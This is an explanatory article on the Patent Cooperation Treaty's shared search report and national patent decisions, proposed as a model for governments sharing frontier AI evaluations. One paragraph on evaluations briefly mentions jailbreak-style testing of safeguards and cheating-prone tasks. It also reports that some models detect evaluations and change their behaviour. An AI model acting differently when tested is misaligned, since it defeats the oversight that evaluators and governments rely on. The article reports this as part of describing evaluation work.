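# One Shared Technical Report, Many National Decisions: The Patent Cooperation Treaty as a Model for Evaluating Frontier AI

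## What is the Patent Cooperation Treaty, and why compare AI evaluation with it?

The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) is an international agreement that lets an inventor seek patents in many countries through a single application. Twenty countries signed it in Washington on 19 June 1970, and it began operating on 1 June 1978. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, administers it. One experienced patent office searches the technical literature on behalf of all the member states and reports on whether the invention looks new. Each state then grants or refuses a patent under its own law.

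Governments have recently begun to test the most powerful AI systems. Like patent offices examining the same invention, they need technical findings about the same systems, but each keeps its own laws and its own view of how much risk to accept. How well the patent arrangement could work for AI testing depends on the details of both fields, starting with what a patent office has to decide.

### Patents, claims and prior art

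A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which may be a product or a process. Generally for 20 years from the filing date, nobody else may make, use, import or sell the invention commercially without the owner's consent. In return, the application must disclose the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the owner, rather than the state, is responsible for enforcing the patent, normally by taking infringers to court.

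The claims in a patent application are short, formal statements that set the scope of the right. Under Article 6 of the treaty, they must define the matter for which the applicant seeks protection, and the description must fully support them. Applicants tend to want broad claims because these cover more rival products. But a broad claim is also more likely to overlap with what other people have already done, and much of examination consists of narrowing claims to avoid that overlap.

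Prior art is what people have already done. In many countries it covers everything available to the public anywhere in the world, in writing or by word of mouth, before the filing date. An inventor's own conference talk can count as prior art against the inventor, although some countries allow a grace period, usually of 6 to 12 months.

An examiner sets each claim against the prior art and applies two main tests. The definitions in WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)* are short. A claimed invention is novel if the prior art does not anticipate it. It involves an inventive step if, given the prior art, it is not obvious to a person skilled in the field. (A further test, industrial applicability, asks only whether some industry could make or use the invention, and few inventions fail it.)

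Suppose an engineer claims an electric kettle with a switch in the handle that cuts the power when the kettle tips over. If an old sales catalogue, in any language, shows such a kettle, the claim fails because it is not new. If the catalogue shows only an ordinary kettle, but a second document describes a tilt switch in a portable heater, the claim is new. The examiner must then decide whether a competent kettle designer would have thought to combine the two. Some examiners would say yes, and others would want a reason for the designer to have looked at heaters.

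Finding the catalogue takes skill and patience, but once an examiner in Munich has found it, an examiner in Tokyo can use it. Examiners have more room for honest disagreement about whether an invention is obvious. Other conditions for a patent depend entirely on national law, so a search cannot resolve differences between countries. Many countries refuse patents on computer programs, plant varieties or methods of medical treatment, while some others generally treat software as eligible.

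### Why one invention needs many patents

There is no world patent. A patent has force only in the country that grants it, or in a group of countries if a regional body such as the European Patent Office grants it. Under the Paris Convention of 1883, the founding treaty of international patent law, patents for the same invention in different countries are independent of one another. A patent granted in one country does not oblige others to grant one, and no country may refuse a patent because another has refused it (WIPO, *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)*).

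Inventors did gain a right of priority from the convention. Someone who files in one member country has 12 months to file in the others, and the later applications are treated as if they had been filed on the first date. This right still governs the timing of most foreign filing.

It did not reduce the work, though. An engineer who wanted to protect the kettle in ten countries had to prepare ten applications within the year, in several languages and ten slightly different forms. Each office that examined patents then searched much the same literature for much the same documents, without access to the other offices' results.

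### From the 1966 recommendation to the treaty

By the mid-1960s the repetition had become a serious administrative problem. The number of applications was growing so fast that by the time an office reached a decision, the applicant might have lost commercial interest in the invention. This account comes from WIPO's *The First Twenty-Five Years of the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)* (1995), by Arpad Bogsch, who drafted most of the treaty and later ran WIPO. The book is celebratory and Bogsch was an interested party, but the outline is clear enough. He dates the decisive step to 8 June 1966, when he and Edward Brenner, the American Commissioner of Patents, drew a diagram of a new system on a blackboard in Washington.

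Formal work on the treaty began a few months later. On 29 September 1966 the Executive Committee of the Paris Union, the group of states belonging to the Paris Convention, observed that many patent applications in any one country duplicated applications elsewhere. It recommended an urgent study of ways to reduce "the duplication of effort both for applicants and national patent offices". BIRPI, the small Geneva secretariat that became WIPO, took on the study.

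Bogsch thought the obvious remedy, a single patent valid everywhere, was impossible then and for the foreseeable future, for two reasons. Countries want the patents in force on their territory to be in their own language. And with a few exceptions, a country does not trust another country's patent office to judge whether an invention deserves a patent. He connected the two reasons, since an examiner in Germany is less likely to understand earlier patents in Japanese than in German.

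A more modest form of centralisation, a single search authority, also failed. Several Western European states already shared a search body in The Hague, the International Patent Institute, and wanted it (and later the European Patent Office) to carry out every search under the new treaty. Other governments would not accept this, so the treaty allows for several authorities and mentions a single International Searching Authority only as a future possibility. The drafters compromised on a common application and a common search, with patents remaining national.

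France, West Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States attended the first substantive meeting on the treaty in February 1967. The organisers kept the word "patent" out of the meeting's title because the Soviet Union mainly protected inventions with inventor's certificates. The treaty later defined "patent" to include these certificates, so countries could share a search even though they had quite different ideas of what an inventor should receive.

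The Washington conference adopted the text unanimously in June 1970. Ratification was slow, partly because national offices feared extra work and patent agents feared losing income. The treaty entered into force on 24 January 1978, but its members delayed the first filings until 1 June so that the new European patent system could open on the same day. Eighteen states were members by then, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Chad and Togo.

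### What the treaty was for

In a 1970 document, the treaty's secretariat set out two general purposes for the treaty. WIPO's *The Need for Improving the Functioning of the PCT System* (2010) reproduces the document at length. One purpose was to spread technical information and help developing countries. The other concerned the procedure for obtaining patents and had two aims.

The first was to save time, work and money for both applicants and patent offices. Applicants would file once, in one language and for one set of fees, and could delay paying for translation until they had seen the search report. Offices would receive a completed search with each foreign application. The potential saving was large because foreign applications outnumbered domestic ones in most countries. The United Kingdom received 38,000 foreign applications in 1969.

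The second aim was to increase the chance of granting strong patents, meaning ones likely to survive a challenge in court, particularly in countries without the means for a thorough search. Most developing countries at the time did not examine applications because they lacked the technical staff and libraries, and a worthless patent in such a country could give a foreign company an undeserved monopoly. According to the document, the international reports would usually enable these countries to grant patents as dependable as those issued by rich countries with many examiners.

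The two aims serve different readers of the same report. A large office can do the search itself, so the report's value to it is the work it saves. A small office cannot do the search, so the report gives it information it would otherwise lack. A report of middling quality might disappoint a large office and still help a small one a good deal.

These were forecasts by a secretariat promoting its own treaty. But it conceded that some offices might well distrust the reports at first and check them. Even those offices, it said, would have a "flying start", because completing and criticising someone else's search takes less work than beginning alone.

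### The treaty's present size

The PCT had 159 member states in August 2026, according to WIPO's *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* (2026). The newest, the Bahamas, became bound by the treaty on 19 August. In July the member states appointed Mexico's patent office as a searching authority, an office that carries out searches under the treaty. WIPO's *PCT Highlights* lists 25 existing searching authorities in addition to Mexico's office.

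Applicants filed about 275,900 international applications in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026*. That is more than in the system's first 17 years combined, but filings have grown by an average of only 0.1% a year since 2020. Applicants from China (73,718), the United States (52,617), Japan (47,922), South Korea (25,016) and Germany (16,441) filed 78% of the total, while those from all the low-income countries together filed 18 applications. The European Patent Office and China's patent office produced 57% of the roughly 264,000 search reports.

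Inventors do not have to use the treaty and can still file separately in each country. In 2024, about 53% of patent applications filed abroad came through the PCT.

It is harder to say how much duplication the system has removed. Bogsch estimated in 1995 that 40,000 international applications would replace a million national ones, assuming each was used in 25 countries. Recent figures suggest a much smaller reduction. Applicants took their international applications forward to national or regional offices about 645,100 times in 2024, or a little over two offices for each international application in a typical recent year. Some of those were regional offices, whose patents can cover dozens of countries, so the average application reaches more than two countries, but it goes through far fewer than 25 separate examinations.

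### Frontier models, evaluations and AI institutes

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A model can lose this status when better ones appear, even if it has not changed. Today's frontier models are general-purpose systems that write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with software tools. A few companies train them, and people in almost every country can use them.

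An evaluation tests and analyses what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To measure ability, testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network. To study behaviour, they might give it a task that is easier to complete by cheating and watch what it does. They test safeguards by attacking them, for instance by looking for wordings that get the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The results depend on the version of the model, the tools it had and how hard the testers tried. The model can also cause errors, because some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

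An AI institute is a government body that evaluates AI models, whatever its official name. Britain founded one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States, Japan and several other countries set up their own, and some of them have run tests together.

### The problem the two fields may share

Suppose a company releases a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Every government whose hospitals, banks and power stations run on that software would want to know how capable the model is and whether the company's safeguards would stop criminals from using it. The underlying facts are the same for every government. Testing is expensive and specialists are scarce. If twenty governments each run their own tests, the company has to arrange secure access twenty times for much the same experiments. Many governments could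 not run the tests at all, so they would be in roughly the same position as the non-examining patent offices in 1970.

The same governments may reasonably want to do different things with the answer. One whose hospitals have old computers might restrict the model until the hospitals have repaired them. Another might want its own security agencies to have the model as soon as possible, and a third might have no legal power to act and only warn its companies. Few governments would let a foreign institute decide for them.

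Governments already share general evidence about AI. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the panel that advised on Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey written by independent experts with full discretion over its content. The survey makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves the decisions to its readers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). But it covers general-purpose AI as a whole, and a government facing a new release needs findings about that particular model in time to act.

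## How does one application produce one report and many national decisions?

The treaty separates an international phase, which produces the shared report, from a national phase, in which each office reaches its own decision. Most deadlines count from the priority date, the day the applicant first filed for the invention anywhere. The national phase usually begins 30 months after that date.

An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. A small company has designed a skin patch that delivers a migraine drug, and its application contains three claims:

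- Claim 1 covers a patch with a membrane that controls how fast the drug leaves it.
- Claim 2 covers the same patch with a temperature sensor and a valve, which slow the drug when the skin gets hot. (Heat speeds a drug's passage through the skin.)
- Claim 3 covers a method of preventing migraine by wearing the patch of claim 2 for the first four hours of sleep each night.

The company files this application with its national patent office on 10 January 2027, which becomes its priority date.

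### From the first filing to the search

The company's 12 months of priority under the Paris Convention run until 10 January 2028. The company uses the time to look for investors and then files one international application. It could have filed internationally from the start, but applicants generally file at home first.

The international application goes to a receiving office, usually the applicant's national office. Some applicants can use a regional office or WIPO itself. The application needs a request, a description, claims, an abstract and any necessary drawings, all in one accepted language. In July 2026 the filing fee was 1,330 Swiss francs, according to WIPO. The search cost roughly 150 to 2,000 francs more, depending on the authority.

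The receiving office reviews the application's form but not its merit. It checks whether the applicant is a national or resident of a member state, whether the language is acceptable, and whether the papers contain what appear to be a description and a claim. If so, the office gives the application an international filing date.

Under Article 11(3) of the treaty, the application counts from its filing date as an ordinary national application in every state it designates, and today a filing covers all the member states. The company therefore has applications pending in 159 countries without having paid for any translations or foreign lawyers, and almost none of those countries' patent offices have seen the application.

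The receiving office keeps one copy and sends another to WIPO and a third to the searching authority. Until publication, the authority may not show the application to anyone else without the applicant's permission. The authorities an applicant can use depend on the receiving office, and some offices offer a choice. The company's searching authority is the European Patent Office.

Rule 42 in WIPO's *Regulations under the PCT* gives the authority three months from the day it receives its copy, or nine months from the priority date, whichever ends later, to produce its report. An applicant who files internationally at month 12 is already past the nine months, so the three-month limit applies. If the papers take a few weeks to arrive, the report is due at about month 16, which for the company is May 2028. The European Patent Office's guideline, reproduced in xepc.eu's *GL-PCT B II 5 Time limit*,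 also gives month 16 as the practical limit. An applicant who skips the national filing has no earlier priority date and can expect the report by about month nine. Authorities sometimes miss these dates.

### What the examiner has to search

Article 15(4) requires the searching authority to try to find as much of the relevant prior art "as its facilities permit", so a large office with good databases must do more than a small one. It also requires every authority, whatever its size, to consult a fixed body of documents known as the minimum documentation.

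Since 1 January 2026, Rule 33 has defined relevant prior art for the search as everything made available to the public anywhere in the world "by any means", if it could help to show whether the invention is new or obvious (the text is in WIPO's *PCT Notification No. 226*). If a rival demonstrated a similar patch at a trade fair in 2025, the demonstration counts even if nobody wrote about it, though an examiner at a desk is unlikely to find it.

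This definition is broad because national laws differ on what counts as prior art. As WIPO explained in its 2010 study of the system, the search is meant to catch anything that any member state might treat as relevant. For the same reason, the search runs up to the international filing date, a year later than the company's priority date. A document published during that year normally does not count against the company's application. But if a national office later finds that the first application did not adequately describe the invention in a claim, that claim loses its priority and the document becomes prior art against it.

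The minimum documentation also changed in January 2026. Before then, it covered the patent collections of the United States and the larger European and Asian countries, plus other patent documents published electronically in English, French, German or Spanish, according to Mondaq's *PCT minimum documentation expands to improve search quality*. An examiner could meet the minimum without looking at a patent that existed only in Turkish. Under the new Rule 34, any national office can have its patents and applications since 1920 included, but only if it supplies them in the required technical form. The minimum also includes published international applications, regional patents and an agreed set of technical literature, according to WIPO.

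The member states also require each searching authority to have at least 100 full-time staff technically qualified to search, a quality management system with internal reviews, and access to the minimum documentation. The authority must contribute its own patents to the shared collection.

Under Rule 39, an authority does not have to search certain subject matter, including mathematical theories, methods of doing business, methods of treating the human body by surgery or therapy, and computer programs that the authority is not equipped to search. It may still search these things if it wishes. WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* acknowledge that the excluded matter can therefore vary from one authority to another.

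This affects claim 3. When the European Patent Office acts as a searching authority, it generally does not search methods of treatment, according to *GL-PCT G II 4.2 Surgery, therapy and diagnostic methods*, another copy of its guidelines, on xepc.eu. The patch is a device, and under the WIPO guidelines, authorities should search devices even when doctors use them in treatment. So the examiner searches claims 1 and 2 and explains in the report why claim 3 was not searched.

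If an examiner finds that the claims cover several unrelated inventions, the authority invites the applicant to pay extra fees. If the applicant declines, the authority searches only the invention that comes first in the claims.

### The letters X, Y, A and E

A search report is mostly a list of documents. Beside each one the examiner puts the numbers of the claims it bears on and a letter for how it bears on them. WIPO's *Administrative Instructions under the Patent Cooperation Treaty* define the two most serious letters:

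- X marks a document that by itself prevents a claim from being new, or from involving an inventive step.
- Y marks a document that defeats the inventive step only in combination with one or more others, where a skilled person would have found the combination obvious.

The letter A marks a background document, which describes the general state of the field without threatening the claim. E marks an earlier patent application or patent that was still unpublished when the applicant filed internationally. Other letters cover special situations, such as P for a document published between the priority date and the international filing date, and L for one that casts doubt on a priority claim.

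A single document can have different letters for different claims, as BlueIron IP's *PCT AI Section 508* illustrates with a document that is X for three claims, Y for a fourth and A for two others. In the company's case the examiner finds four documents and fills in the report like this:

| Document | Claim 1: patch | Claim 2: patch with sensor | Claim 3: method of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application published in 2021, showing a patch with the same membrane | X | Y | not searched |
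| Article from 2019 on a hospital drug pump that slows down when the patient's skin warms | no entry | Y | not searched |
| Review of drug patches from 2023 | A | A | not searched |
| Another firm's application, filed in August 2026 and published in February 2028, showing a patch with the membrane, sensor and valve | E | E | not searched |

The 2021 application shows everything in claim 1, so that claim is not new. The patch it describes has no sensor, so the application alone cannot defeat claim 2. But adding the pump's temperature control to that patch would produce what claim 2 covers, and the examiner thinks this step would be obvious to a designer.

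The fourth document is an application from another firm that had the idea first, but nobody outside that firm could have read it in January 2027. The regulations leave it out of the prior art for the international opinion. The examiner must still draw attention to it under Rule 64.3, which xepc.eu's *R.64 PCT Prior Art for International Preliminary Examination* reproduces, because many countries count earlier unpublished applications under their own law. Without such a national rule, a country might grant two patents for the same invention.

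When examiners are unsure, the WIPO guidelines tell them to keep a document whose publication date is doubtful and to cite borderline documents readily, since the national offices make the final decision on novelty. If several documents are equally relevant, the examiner should normally cite only one, to save costs. The examiner should also identify the relevant passage, so that a national office does not have to translate the whole document.

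The report must also show where the examiner looked. It lists the technical classes searched and may name the databases. Under the WIPO guidelines, an examiner who mentions a keyword search must supply the keywords. Some authorities also record the full search history so that national examiners can judge how far to rely on the search. A national examiner who sees that the search for the patch used only the word "patch" would know to try "transdermal".

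Under Rule 43*bis* of the WIPO regulations, the authority must produce a written opinion at the same time as the report. The opinion states whether each searched claim appears to be new, to involve an inventive step and to be usable in industry, with supporting documents and an explanation. The examiner tells the company that claim 1 is not new and that claim 2 is new but obvious, though both are usable in industry. The examiner gives no view on claim 3.

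### From the report to the national offices

The company now has about two months before publication. If it withdraws the application in time, WIPO does not publish it and the invention stays secret, which may suit a company that would rather keep improving the patch. It can instead amend its claims once, under Article 19, as long as it adds nothing beyond what the original application disclosed.

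The company goes ahead without changing anything. In July 2028, soon after month 18, WIPO publishes the application online with the search report, and the written opinion becomes public at the same time. Competitors and the national offices can now read all three.

Until month 22, the company can also ask a second authority for a supplementary search, which is useful if the first one may have missed documents in a particular language. Ten authorities offered this in March 2024, including those of Russia, Türkiye and Singapore, according to WIPO's *Summary of the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) (1970)*. The second authority lists any further documents it finds but writes no opinion.

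The other option is international preliminary examination, a second assessment of the same three questions. An applicant who receives a bad written opinion must request this examination to argue with the examiner, and can then submit amendments and arguments and have an interview. For the patch, the company might limit claim 2 to one type of valve that neither the 2021 application nor the pump article describes. The authority then issues a final report on the amended claims.

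The company decides not to pay for preliminary examination. In such cases, WIPO reissues the written opinion, with the same contents, as an "international preliminary report on patentability". Under Rule 44*bis* of the WIPO regulations, it sends this report to the national offices no earlier than month 30. The title can mislead newcomers because the report doesn't grant a patent and can be entirely negative.

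The company's 30 months end on 10 July 2029, though some countries allow longer. By the deadline, it must pay the national fee in each country where it wants a patent, supply a translation where the office needs one and, in many places, appoint a local agent. These are usually the largest costs before grant. If the company does nothing in a country, the application lapses there as if the company had withdrawn it. The company goes forward in three countries, A, B and C, so most of its 159 pending applications lapse.

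A national office may not examine the application before the deadline passes unless the applicant expressly asks it to (Article 23). The delay gives the applicant up to 18 months more than the Paris Convention alone would allow, and it is a large part of what applicants pay for. As a result, the shared report is often more than a year old before a national examiner has reason to read it.

Each office must then let the applicant amend the claims again, within its own time limit and largely under its own rules. The claims a national examiner reviews can therefore differ from those the searching authority saw. A small change may leave the search as useful as before. But if the applicant added a feature from the description that the searcher had no reason to look for, the national office would have to search for that feature itself.

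### The clauses that keep the decision national

The treaty's member states gave up some control over the form of applications, but not over their substance. Under Article 27(1), no national law may impose requirements on the form or contents of an international application that differ from the treaty's. A national office can't reject the company's application because it prefers wider margins or a different order of sections.

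Article 27(5) of the Patent Cooperation Treaty leaves each state free to set "such substantive conditions of patentability as it desires". Under the same clause, the definition of prior art in the treaty and its regulations applies only to the international procedure, and a state may use its own definition when it decides whether to grant a patent. Article 27 also leaves states free to take the measures they think necessary for their national security.

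Under Article 33(1), preliminary examination aims to produce a "preliminary and non-binding opinion" on whether the invention appears to be new, inventive and industrially applicable. These criteria serve only the international examination, and any state may apply additional or different ones under Article 33(5). A country could agree with every finding in the opinion and still refuse the patent, for instance because it does not grant patents for that kind of invention. It could also reject unfavorable findings and grant the patent.

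Article 35(2) bars the report from containing any statement on whether the invention "is or seems to be patentable or unpatentable" under any national law. So the European examiner can write that claim 2 lacks an inventive step as the treaty defines it, but cannot add that country B should refuse the claim. The restriction is practical, since no examiner knows 159 patent laws. It also spares national offices and courts from having to contradict a foreign official's reading of their own law.

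Articles 33 and 35 are in the chapter on optional preliminary examination, which the company never requested. Their protections for national offices still cover an ordinary case, because Rule 43*bis* applies Article 33(2) to (6) and Article 35(2) and (3) to the written opinion as well. The rule leaves out Article 33(1), which contains the word "non-binding", but WIPO describes the written opinion as non-binding too, and nothing in the treaty would make it binding.

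Under Article 42, a national office that receives a preliminary examination report may not require the applicant to supply papers from another such office's examination of the same application. If country A had already refused the patch, country B could not make the company hand over the refusal. B's examiner could still look for A's file, because the article restricts only what an office may demand of the applicant. Even so, the rule fits a system in which the offices share an opening report and then work separately.

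All these clauses make the opinion less useful. The examiner measures the patch against definitions written for the international procedure, which may match no country's law exactly. A favourable opinion therefore predicts the result in a given country only as far as that country's law resembles the treaty's definitions. WIPO says that national offices should consider the report, but the treaty leaves them to decide how much to rely on it.

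### One drug patch, three lawful results

The three offices receive the same report in July 2029. All three refuse claim 1, because the 2021 application shows the same patch and each country's law requires an invention to be new. They reach different decisions on the other two claims.

The examiner in country A agrees with the written opinion on claim 2, reasoning that a patch designer worried about overheating would naturally look at other drug-delivery devices and soon find the pump. Country A also excludes methods of treatment from patents, as the United Kingdom does. (The Intellectual Property Office's *Examination guidelines for patent applications relating to medical inventions* discuss the British exclusion, which is in section 4A(1) of the Patents Act.) Claim 3 therefore fails without a search, and the company gets no patent in country A.

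Country B's courts are stricter about combining documents, and require something in the earlier documents themselves to point a skilled person towards the combination. The pump article concerns hospital equipment and never mentions patches, and the 2021 application never mentions heat. The examiner there accepts that both documents are relevant and were public in time, but finds that claim 2 involves an inventive step. Country B excludes methods of treatment as well, so the company gets a patent on claim 2 alone.

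Claim 2 fails in country C because of the E document. The other firm had filed its application there in August 2026, and the law of country C treats an earlier application in its own office as prior art from its filing date, whether or not it has been published. The patch with the sensor is therefore not new there. The other firm never filed in A or B, so its application did not count against the company in those countries.

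But country C allows patents on methods of treatment. The report does not help its examiner with claim 3, so the examiner searches the medical literature and finds no earlier suggestion of wearing such a patch for the first four hours of sleep. The other firm's application does not mention a schedule either. The examiner decides that the schedule was not obvious, and the company gets a patent on claim 3 alone.

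The company ends up with nothing in one country, a patent on the device in another and a patent on the treatment in the third. The outcomes differ because the countries have different rules about obviousness, unpublished applications and medical treatment, all of which Article 27(5) leaves to each state. No office broke the treaty, and no examiner disputed what the four documents showed.

The gap in the search for claim 3 has another cause, which is that the company's searching authority does not normally search treatment methods. An authority that did could have given country C's examiner a list of documents to start from. The company would also have known, 14 months before the national phase, whether its one successful claim in country C had a chance.

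## How much of the shared report do national offices reuse?

A national office reuses the shared report when it uses it in place of work it would otherwise do itself. In the migraine patch case, all three examiners accepted the search report's list of documents. Each could lawfully have set the report aside and started a new search, or copied its conclusions without opening any of the documents. The treaty allows all of these, so its text doesn't show how much reuse there is.

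There are three ways to measure reuse. WIPO has asked offices what they do. Researchers have compared the documents that different offices cite against the same invention, and have checked whether examiners record less work when another office has already reported on it. These methods can give different answers. An office may find the report useful and still repeat the search. Two examiners may cite the same document because one followed the other, or because any competent examiner would have found it. An examiner who searches less than usual may trust the report, or may just have an easy case.

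### What offices told WIPO

In November 2009 WIPO sent a questionnaire about the system to patent offices, foreign ministries, diplomatic missions in Geneva and observer organisations. Every office that answered the question on search reports found the reports useful. But the offices differed a great deal in how far they relied on them. In its 2010 study, WIPO described four common practices:

- Some offices carry out a full search in every case. Their examiners use the report to decide where to look, and to cross-check what they find.
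- Some usually accept the search as adequate for documents in the searching authority's language, and routinely add a search of documents in their own.
- Some routinely make a top-up search, a limited extra search to fill gaps in the report. It looks for earlier patent applications that came out after the international search. The examiner then decides, case by case, whether to look any further.
- Some accept the report without question, either as a matter of policy or because they have nobody to search.

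An office of the first kind would search drug patches and temperature controls from the beginning when examining the patch, and would probably find the same 2021 application. A Korean examiner following the second practice might search only Korean documents. Top-up searches can find applications published after the report. The rival firm's application came out in time for the European examiner to list it, but if the firm had filed four months later, it would have come out in June 2028, a month after the report, and only a top-up search would have found it.

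WIPO did not say how many offices followed each practice, but its staff had given a rough idea two years earlier in *Enhancing the Value of International Search and Preliminary Examination under the PCT* (2008). They wrote that only a few offices, such as those of Singapore and Australia, let the report replace their own search, or used the opinion as the basis for a patent or a shorter examination. Many others carried out a full national search and examination and made very limited use of the opinion.

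Some offices repeated the search even when they had written the international report themselves. Within a single office, the first examiner's search normally stands until the end of the case, apart from a top-up search. A second examiner would sometimes find something better, but no office has several examiners search every application, because it would cost too much. But WIPO estimated that one office could search and examine effectively the same application four or more times, across related filings and stages. WIPO argued that when an office repeats its own international search, other offices will assume the first search was poor.

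A second search can add to the report, as when a Turkish examiner searches Turkish patents after a Japanese authority has searched Japanese ones. WIPO had earlier spoken of "minimising duplication", which worried applicants and governments. The 2010 study explained that the aim was to let offices do less work while remaining at least as confident in the patents they granted, not to stop them searching.

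Examiners who choose how much extra searching to do tend to search further when a report lists only A documents, which provide background and don't threaten any claim. This is reasonable because a national examiner can check an X document by reading it, for example to see whether the 2021 application shows the patch in claim 1. When a report lists only A documents, the examiner has to trust that the searcher looked and found nothing serious.

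Offices rely less on the written opinion than on the search report. Some told WIPO that their first letter to the applicant usually followed the opinion closely or simply asked the applicant to address its objections, though a few did this only for opinions from particular authorities. Others found the reasoning too thin or had different standards, especially for inventive step. Even offices that could rely largely on the opinion for novelty and inventive step often had to examine whether the claims were clear and whether the application explained the invention well enough to reproduce it. Authorities may comment on these matters but don't have to.

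The survey records what offices were willing to tell WIPO, which runs the system. Fees offer a partial check, because if the international report saved an office much work, the office might be expected to charge less for applications that came with one. WIPO found that offices generally reduced their national fees little or not at all, though some gave a discount for reports from certain authorities. But fees are weak evidence, because governments set them for many reasons and most examining offices lose money on searches.

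National offices sometimes had no report to reuse. In 2009, WIPO published 26% of international applications without a search report because the authority had not finished it. Over 6% of search reports came more than 30 months after the priority date, when the national phase might already have begun. An office without the report had to wait for it or search without help.

### When examiners cite the same documents

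Examiners' citations partly show what they relied on. An American examiner who refuses a claim as not new or as obvious must identify the documents that justify the refusal. These serve much the same purpose as the X and Y documents in a European search report. Researchers can therefore compare the two lists for a single invention and count the documents that appear in both. They treat the American and Japanese versions of the same patent as one document, so that a difference in language isn't counted as a disagreement.

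The lists overlap surprisingly little. For inventions with applications in the United States, Europe and Japan, only about a fifth of the documents American examiners cited in refusals were also X or Y documents for European examiners. The Americans may still have considered the European work. As WIPO pointed out, much technology is described in several documents, and examiners choose among them partly for convenience. An American examiner might reject claim 2 of the patch application by citing an American patent on the hospital pump instead of the 2019 article about it. WIPO's staff would consider the new citation better only if it led the applicant to narrow or drop claims that the article had not.

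The timing of refusals gives a better test, because American examiners who use European searches should cite more of the same documents once the European report is out. *Are Patent Offices Substitutes?* (Petit, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie and Gimeno-Fabra, 2021) describes research on about 40,000 inventions with priority dates between 2003 and 2010 as the only significant earlier evidence on the question. In that research, American refusals issued after the European report were more likely than earlier ones to rest on a document that the Europeans had marked X or Y. In a simple comparison, the rise was clear for inventions first filed in Europe or Japan but hard to see for those first filed in the United States.

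Time alone would not explain this, because the overlap shrank as cases went on. Applicants change their claims in response to refusals, and examiners then need different documents. The documents listed in an international search report were also far more likely than others to serve as grounds for refusal in both offices. Applicants are responsible for some of the sharing. American rules require them to disclose any relevant information they have, so an applicant who receives a European search report must pass it on to the American office.

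A matching citation shows that the information probably travelled, but not that anyone saved work, since the American examiner may have done a full search before adopting the European document. More overlap isn't always better either, and citation counts don't show when it is. An examiner with a colleague's list could use the spare time to look in places the colleague missed, which would improve the combined search. Or the examiner could stop looking, and the two might then find less than if they had worked separately.

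The Japanese Patent Office studied 3,597 international applications that it had searched itself and 5,311 that the American office had searched, all filed in 2004 or 2005. *The Screening Function of International Search Authorities under the Patent Cooperation Treaty* (Okada, 2020) reports that examiners added a significant number of documents in the national phase. It also notes that the European, Japanese and American offices together studied whether international reports were useful in 2001 and 2002. They concluded that the reports helped them, but did not publish the details.

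Petit and colleagues put the overlap in citations much higher, at between 49% and 86% depending on the offices. This is an upper limit, because they could not easily tell whether two references were to the same document and so compared the number of citations on each side. If a searching authority cited eight documents and the national office cited ten, they counted eight possible matches, even though there might have been none. They had better data for technology classes, the categories that patent offices use to sort inventions and examiners use to choose where to search. The authority had already covered between 19% and 75% of the classes that a national office searched.

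### How much work the report saves

Petit and colleagues mainly set out to measure saved work. Petit and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie are economists at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and Gimeno-Fabra works both there and at the European Patent Office. They chose 2,400 inventions with priority dates in 2003 or 2006, each with an application at the European, Japanese and American offices, and copied the details of every examination by hand from the public files.

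Their summary mentions 7,200 PCT patents, which is misleading. That figure counts all the applications for the 2,400 inventions, and about 30% of the inventions did not go through the PCT. After the economists removed cases without a usable search and fields where the three laws differ substantially, such as software and some medical inventions, 1,196 PCT inventions remained. The main statistical comparisons use 1,137 of them.

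The design uses the fact that each of these offices is both a searching authority and a national office. The Japanese office, for example, examines some applications for which it produced the international report and others for which the European office produced it. The economists treat its work on the first group as a search from scratch. If Japanese examiners rely on foreign reports, they should record less work on the second group. The economists counted the technology classes searched, the documents cited and, for applications that became patents, the substantive letters the office sent before granting. They then adjusted for the number of claims, the field, the year, whether the applicant had asked for preliminary examination, and whether the other two offices had granted a patent.

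| National office | Classes searched | Documents cited | Letters before grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34% fewer after a European report, 37% fewer after an American one | 17% and 18% fewer | 24% fewer after a European report, no clear change after an American one |
| American | 25% fewer after a European report, 29% fewer after a Japanese one | 33% and 24% fewer | 38% and 43% fewer |
| European | no clear change | 19% fewer after a Japanese report, 13% fewer after an American one | no clear change |

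The study's headline reductions of up to 37%, 33% and 43% are the largest in each column, and the economists put the average reduction at 20% to 30%. The underlying numbers are small. On average, a Japanese examiner searched 2.3 classes after the office's own report and about 1.5 after a foreign one, and an American examiner sent 4.1 letters after the office's own report and about 2.4 after a foreign one.

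Foreign reports also changed what examiners cited and when. Japanese patents made up 88% of the patents that Japanese examiners cited after a report from their own office, 78% after a European report, and 72% after an American one. American examiners made 43% of their citations at the first opportunity when their own office had done the international search, and nearly 80% when the European or Japanese office had done it, which would let applicants see the documents cited against them much earlier. Both changes are consistent with examiners taking documents from the shared report.

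The European office is the exception. When another authority had reported, it cited fewer documents but searched as many classes and sent about as many letters. This fits its procedure, because when another authority has done the international search, the European office in most cases draws up its own supplementary search report before examining the application.

The table does not measure hours saved, because the economists counted what examiners wrote in the file, and an examiner may search a class quickly or slowly. The results may also reflect differences between applicants, who tend to use the authority nearest home. Most applications with an American international report therefore probably came from American firms, which may differ from foreign firms in how broadly they claim and how hard they argue. The adjustments do not account for the applicant's country.

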